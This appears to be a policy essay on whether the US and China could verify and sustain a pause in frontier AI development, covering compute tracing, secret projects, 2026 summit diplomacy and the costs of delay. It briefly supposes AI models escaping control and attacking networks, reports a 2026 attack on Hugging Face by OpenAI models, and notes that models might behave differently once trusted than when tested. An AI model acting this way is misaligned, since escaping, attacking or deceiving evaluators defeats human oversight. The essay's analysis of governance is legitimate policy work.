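However, Plan A estimates the time to reach something beyond the frozen frontier. If runaway self-improvement needed ten times the frontier's effective compute, a project with 1.5 percent would take a little over six years at the old rate and about 12 and a half years at half that rate. Plan A's estimate is therefore plausible if regulators slow research and the frontier stops well short of runaway self-improvement, but too optimistic if either assumption fails.

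AI that does AI research could upset both assumptions. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic had plenty of chips, while a secret project would have to divide a small supply between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. Still, if the halving time fell to four months, a project with 1.5 percent would catch up in two years. A member of the Plan A team writes in *Additional Research for Plan A* that secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has automated coding. In the story, the deal starts a year before that point. AI already does most of the coding at Google DeepMind, so governments may have little of that year left.

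### Policing research

Limits on compute work better the more slowly AI methods improve, so governments have a reason to control research too. Controlling research would interfere with people's lives much more than controlling chips.

Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and most other people hardly notice. He guesses that the chip industry, now about as regulated as the average American industry, would become more regulated than 95 percent of industries. He considers the ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download, a real loss of freedom. He admits that a less idealistic government might adopt that ban and leave out the parts of the plan that spread power more widely.

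Rules on research would apply to what people say, write and try out on small computers. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban in the MIRI draft. A commenter on *AI 2040* would ideally go further and make it illegal to found an AI laboratory, pay an AI researcher or train to become one. The commenter cites American secrecy rules on radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that such controls can last. But those rules covered military work that few outsiders needed, whereas universities and companies around the world now use AI methods in their ordinary work.

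Milder regulation might not keep up with companies that bend the rules. The critic who expects at most a twofold slowdown imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper on how it made its model more pleasant to use, and academics suspecting that the method also made the model more capable. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it raises the matter with India, other companies have copied the method. The critic expects companies that bend the rules to gain ground.

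Interviews would also work better in some countries than in others. An American researcher who reports a secret project can go to a journalist or Congress, while a Chinese one would risk far more. Despite its size, the Soviet germ weapons programme stayed largely hidden from the West until an insider defected. In Plan A's story, reliable lie detectors help solve this problem in the late 2030s. One author thinks such detectors are about two-thirds likely once AI reaches the level of the best human experts. A government that could make every scientist take such a test could also ask about other things, including politics.

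Controlling compute slows some research without anyone monitoring conversations. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that the most important methods show their value mainly in large training runs, researchers without many chips will have trouble finding the next one. But compute controls would not stop researchers from discovering a method that works on modest hardware, and a state could use that method with far fewer chips than any inspector would look for.

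### How long a pause could last

If governments froze the frontier now, a rival with hidden compute equal to 3 percent of the frontier's would catch up in about 40 months, assuming the compute needed halves every eight months. It would take 25 months if the halving time were five months, and 20 if AI research cut it to four. Present verification could therefore support a pause of roughly two to three years, or perhaps four if the hidden share were closer to Plan A's estimate. For the first year or two, inspectors would have no dependable way to check what a large data centre was running, so governments would have to switch off many of the largest ones or accept considerable uncertainty about them.

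These figures assume that nobody discovers the secret project. The Plan A team member who compared the project's compute with that of the leading companies gives it about a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. One critic on *AI 2040* thinks that spies alone would probably expose it. The critic may be right, but a government deciding whether to rely on a pause would be unwise to count on a defector.

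Holding a rival back for ten years would require both near-complete tracing and slower research. A rival that hid only 0.25 percent would still catch up in under six years if research continued at the old rate. If regulators also halved that rate, catching up would take about eleven and a half years.

Monitoring would also have to become faster as AI improved. Davidson warns in Forethought that if inspectors took several days to detect a violation, runaway self-improvement might already be over. A cheat might also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system. He suggests requiring AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but inspectors would have to check that the cheat's systems complied.

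## Would governments sign, enforce and keep an agreement?

Even if inspectors could make a pause of two or three years reasonably safe, the American and Chinese governments would still have to want one. In 2026 they agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other about accidents, but not to slow down.

### What the two presidents agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A White House fact sheet on the September summit announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other.

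Such a channel could be useful in an emergency. For example, if an American model escaped and broke into Chinese networks, a quick warning might keep Chinese leaders from mistaking the accident for an attack. But the channel doesn't limit what either country can build. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the new working groups for keeping problems from escalating.

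On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he hoped the dialogue would let the two countries exchange methods for testing models before release and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He added that their interests would not always coincide. The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

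Trump and Xi then talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work.

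It is unclear which operations count as "major" and how much human involvement is enough. A drone that finds and destroys a single tank might not count as a major operation, and an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day without studying them might count as human involvement. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge covers more than that agreement but is much vaguer.

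Neither government has reported making any commitment at these meetings to slow down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using to break into computer systems.

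### China's account of the talks

Chinese officials describe the same arrangements but call for more. *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the AI dialogue and incident channel among the results of the September summit. The White House said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English text still uses "artificial intelligence".

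Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). In October he proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention the pledge on military decisions that Bessent described.

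Reuters reports that Trump said he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. The same day, he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

China's calls for global rules are weak evidence of what it would sign, because it risks little by proposing rules that the United States has said it will reject. China's response to a detailed American offer would be better evidence. Wang hinted at China's terms in September, when he said that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). He was talking about the whole relationship, but an agreement that preserved America's lead in AI would be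 hard to reconcile with that principle.

### Support for limits inside the United States

On September 29, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

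A safety team does not stop a company from building a more capable model, and a company can abandon a voluntary promise. But Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a conspiracy earlier that month, so even these steps suggest that his administration feels some pressure to act. The auditors would also gain experience that inspectors would need under an international agreement.

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Another law firm, WilmerHale, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Still, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour AI safety did well. Transformer now considers a strong AI law much more likely.

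But Congress cannot make a president negotiate with China, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so it would need support from many Republicans. Kokotajlo's suggested first step, a law capping the share of compute that companies use for research and training, could be taken without a treaty, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Countries that stay outside

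Even if the United States and China signed, other countries could refuse. Carlsmith thinks some would, even in quite optimistic scenarios, and gives North Korea as an example. He cares more about whether the United States and China would both join willingly or one would have to pressure the other.

Members could refuse to sell chips to such countries, a penalty like the Montreal Protocol's, because the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on a few factories. They would also have to stop outsiders from renting chips abroad, which the Commerce Department tried to do in November. If better methods kept halving the compute needed every eight months, as estimated, an outsider with 1 percent of the frontier's compute would take about four and a half years to catch up. A few poorly equipped outsiders would therefore not undermine a short pause unless they stole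 a frontier model.

Some writers would deal with hold-outs by winning first. In a 2024 essay that Carlsmith discusses, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt such an offer, because a country that has won decisively no longer needs to keep its promises. The coalition would also have to race to win, so it would already have run the risks that restraint is meant to avoid.

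### Enforcement without a war

A member might also expel the inspectors and start rebuilding. Carlsmith thinks other members may have to threaten cyberattacks or air strikes to deter this. He also thinks that the more an agreement relies on such threats, the greater the risk of a war between great powers. He considers deterrence by sabotage dangerously unstable, partly because a country might learn to defend its data centres.

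The United States and the Soviet Union handled one serious violation without force. In 1983 American officials discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States complained for six years, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The Americans could wait because an unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no sudden advantage, but a forbidden AI training run might produce a dangerous model within months. Members of an AI agreement could still decide in advance on penalties short of an attack, such as cutting off the violator's supply of chips and spare parts or releasing the other members from the limit it broke. These penalties would work best before the violator had built much, so detecting violations early would reduce the need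 for force.

### Approving new models without giving away secrets

Unless an agreement is meant to halt AI permanently, someone has to decide when a more capable system is safe enough to build. Carlsmith sees this as a major obstacle, though he points out that the job is familiar within a single country. A company would give a regulator its safety case, a detailed argument that the new system will not cause a catastrophe. The regulator would keep the company's secrets and would not build AI itself, just as the US aviation authority certifies planes without making them.

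No regulator is that neutral between the United States and China. The safety case for a frontier model might reveal how its developer trained it. If an international body employed Chinese experts, or people secretly working for China, American officials would expect the training methods to reach Beijing. A hidden Chinese project could then use them to catch up sooner, which would shorten the time the agreement was meant to provide. Chinese officials would worry about American spies for the same reasons.

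The rivals could avoid this problem by sharing all their research, as in Plan A, but the leader would give up its lead in methods. Approving nothing would be simpler but would leave them no way to resume development. If one country imposed the limits on everyone else, it could approve its own systems without showing them to rivals, but it would hold enormous power. Carlsmith hopes for something in between, perhaps with AI tools that check a safety case without revealing it.

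Bessent's proposed testing exchange might help with part of the problem. The two countries could agree on a set of tests, and each could let the other's experts ask a new model a limited number of questions without seeing its code. A few thousand answers would reveal far less than the 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported. But good answers would not prove that the model was safe, because it might behave differently once people relied on it and the experts could not examine how its developer had trained it.

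Any standard for approval might also have to change over time. Carlsmith expects some secret projects to evade even a good agreement. If one was close to building a dangerous system, he thinks it could make sense to approve a legally developed system on weaker evidence of safety than before. This is reasonable, but it gives a government that wants to move faster a motive to exaggerate what its rival is hiding.

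### Changes of government

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports the remark as a sign of warmth, but an understanding that depends on two leaders may not outlast them. Trump's term ends in January 2029. He withdrew from the Iran deal that his predecessor had made, and the New START nuclear treaty expired in February, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes.

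Scott Alexander thinks the monitoring technology in Plan A could be ready in one to two years. If the two countries signed an AI agreement and began that work in late 2027, they might finish only around the time Trump left office. His successor could then end the agreement before it had restrained anyone for long.

Governments can slow withdrawal. A treaty can require a long notice period, and Congress can write limits on AI companies into law, which a president cannot repeal alone. Officials who deal with each other regularly may also keep an arrangement going when leaders change. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on contacts between officials and armed forces suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

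None of this would restrain a determined president for many years. But a short pause doesn't have to last through many elections, and Carlsmith thinks the first few years of extra safety research would be the most valuable.

### Who would hold the power

Carlsmith supports restraint but worries most that it could concentrate power. His concern is mainly with enforcement between countries. Within a country, the government already decides which planes and medicines companies may sell. Between countries there is no neutral party to set and enforce limits, so the same country or coalition might both enforce them and control the most capable AI.

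He is especially wary of plans in which one country, even a democracy, gains military dominance through AI and then imposes restraint on the rest. He also finds the surveillance needed to police research much more frightening than controls on chips.

A race can also concentrate power, because its winner may gain the kind of dominance that the critics fear. Even a government that doubts AI could escape human control might accept limits to stop a rival from gaining that dominance. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and adding clauses that end their powers unless governments renew them. Such clauses would protect against abuse but also give governments regular chances to let the agreement lapse.

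### Losing ground to authoritarian states

Restraint could also help authoritarian countries overtake democratic ones. Carlsmith expects that in practice the leader might well lose some or all of its lead under an agreement, even if in theory an agreement could stop every country where it is. China would have more time to catch up, and it might learn American methods during the approval process. He thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this.

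Some supporters of a pause reply that permanent authoritarian rule would be much less bad than extinction, or that it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence because nobody is likely to control it. Carlsmith does not think either reply is strong enough to set aside the danger of authoritarian rule. The second reply depends on how hard control turns out to be. An American lead is worth little if the chance of control is small, but the larger that chance, the more the lead is worth and the weaker the case for a pause.

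Negotiators would have little room to compromise, because many Americans would object to an agreement that let China catch up in AI and Chinese leaders would object to one that kept China behind. They might settle on a middle course, such as letting the gap narrow slowly while inspectors gain experience, but only if both sides feared the race more than they disliked the terms.

### How long a delay is worth

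A pause would also delay any benefits of advanced AI. In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this delay from the point of view of people alive today. According to Carlsmith's summary, Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve people's lives. Anyone who dies during a delay would miss these benefits. Another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of death from superintelligence by enough to outweigh the risk of dying from something else during that year.

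Bostrom concludes that even a perfectly run pause should generally be short. It might last a few years at most once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This can hold even if the risk from superintelligence starts as high as 99 percent, because the speed at which further research reduces that risk matters most.

As a simplified example, suppose the risk from AI is 20 percent today, so people have an 80 percent chance of surviving if developers go ahead now. Bostrom puts the average person's yearly risk of death from other causes at 2.5 percent. If developers wait a year, 97.5 percent of people live to see the launch, and the risk from AI must fall below about 17.9 percent for the wait to be worthwhile. Carlsmith prefers a yearly death rate of 0.75 percent, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. At that rate, the risk from AI has to fall only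 to about 19.4 percent.

Carlsmith mainly objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. If humanity's survival is what counts, the relevant risk of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, destroys civilisation first, which he puts at about 0.1 percent a year. The table combines this figure with an invented assumption that research cuts the risk from AI by a fifth each year, and shows when waiting another year would stop being worthwhile.

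| What waiting puts at risk | Yearly risk | Fall in AI risk needed in the first year | Best length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 2.1 percentage points | 3 years |
| People alive today, Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 0.6 points | 8 years |
| Civilisation, Carlsmith's rate | 0.1% | 0.08 points | 17 years |

Bostrom's and Carlsmith's death rates probably differ because Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left and spreads the risk of death evenly over that time, while Carlsmith counts the deaths in a single year. Carlsmith's figure is better for a short delay. During a longer delay, the people alive today would grow older and their yearly risk of death would rise towards Bostrom's figure.

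Carlsmith also doubts that Bostrom's model describes what people want. If it did, they should already be devoting their lives to surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they are not. He adds that less capable AI could make waiting safer by curing diseases, though it could also make it more dangerous by helping people create new ones. He concludes that a delay of at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, is probably worthwhile.

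Carlsmith also accepts part of Bostrom's argument. Some campaigners would keep a pause going even if the risk from AI was 1 percent or less, or until someone could formally prove that development was safe. Carlsmith thinks this ignores what people lose by waiting. But his calculation assumes that governments can start and stop a pause wisely, and he is much less confident that real governments would.

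### Would an accident change governments' minds?

Carlsmith calls political will the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint, but he expects it could change quickly as AI affects more people's lives and the evidence of danger grows. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who point out that the Allies mobilised at least 60 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Governments can do a great deal when they are frightened enough, but the Allies were fighting an enemy that had already attacked them. A pause would require rivals to cooperate against a danger that some of their leaders do not believe in.

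Many people therefore expect governments to act only after a serious accident. Past disasters have often led to agreements. Governments wrote a convention on lifeboats and ships' radios less than two years after the *Titanic* sank in 1912. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, and they kept testing underground for decades.

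The closest precedent for the new incident channel is a convention that governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. It requires countries to report the time, place and nature of any nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. Soviet leaders had waited more than two days to announce the Chernobyl accident, and by then monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. The negotiators could work from guidelines on such reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

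Accidents have been less effective at producing burdensome limits. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed binding rules requiring countries to improve old reactors as well as new ones. Other governments rejected the proposal in 2015 and issued a non-binding declaration instead. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they did so without the United States. The Soviet Union lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

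These cases are only examples, and people remember disasters that led to treaties more easily than those that did not. Still, the cases suggest that governments act fastest when the cause is obvious and the remedy requires little of them or is already drafted. Reporting accidents is a much smaller commitment than giving up a technology. The AI record so far fits this pattern. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September. The attack may have helped, but it cannot have started the talks, because Bessent was already speaking about guardrails with China in May.

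An accident could also make the race worse. Governments might disagree about whether an AI system had escaped or a rival had used it deliberately. Bessent's argument that America needs better models to defend itself against Chinese ones shows how officials can treat an attack as a reason to go faster. An accident would make the best case for restraint if it clearly came from a loss of control, frightened both countries, and did limited damage. Nobody can arrange such an accident, and one involving a superintelligence might leave nobody able to respond.

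Governments could draft the limits, test inspections on a few data centres and pay for the monitoring equipment now, in case they later change their minds about an agreement. If they start only after a disaster, they will need another one to two years to build the equipment, and by then the political will may have faded.
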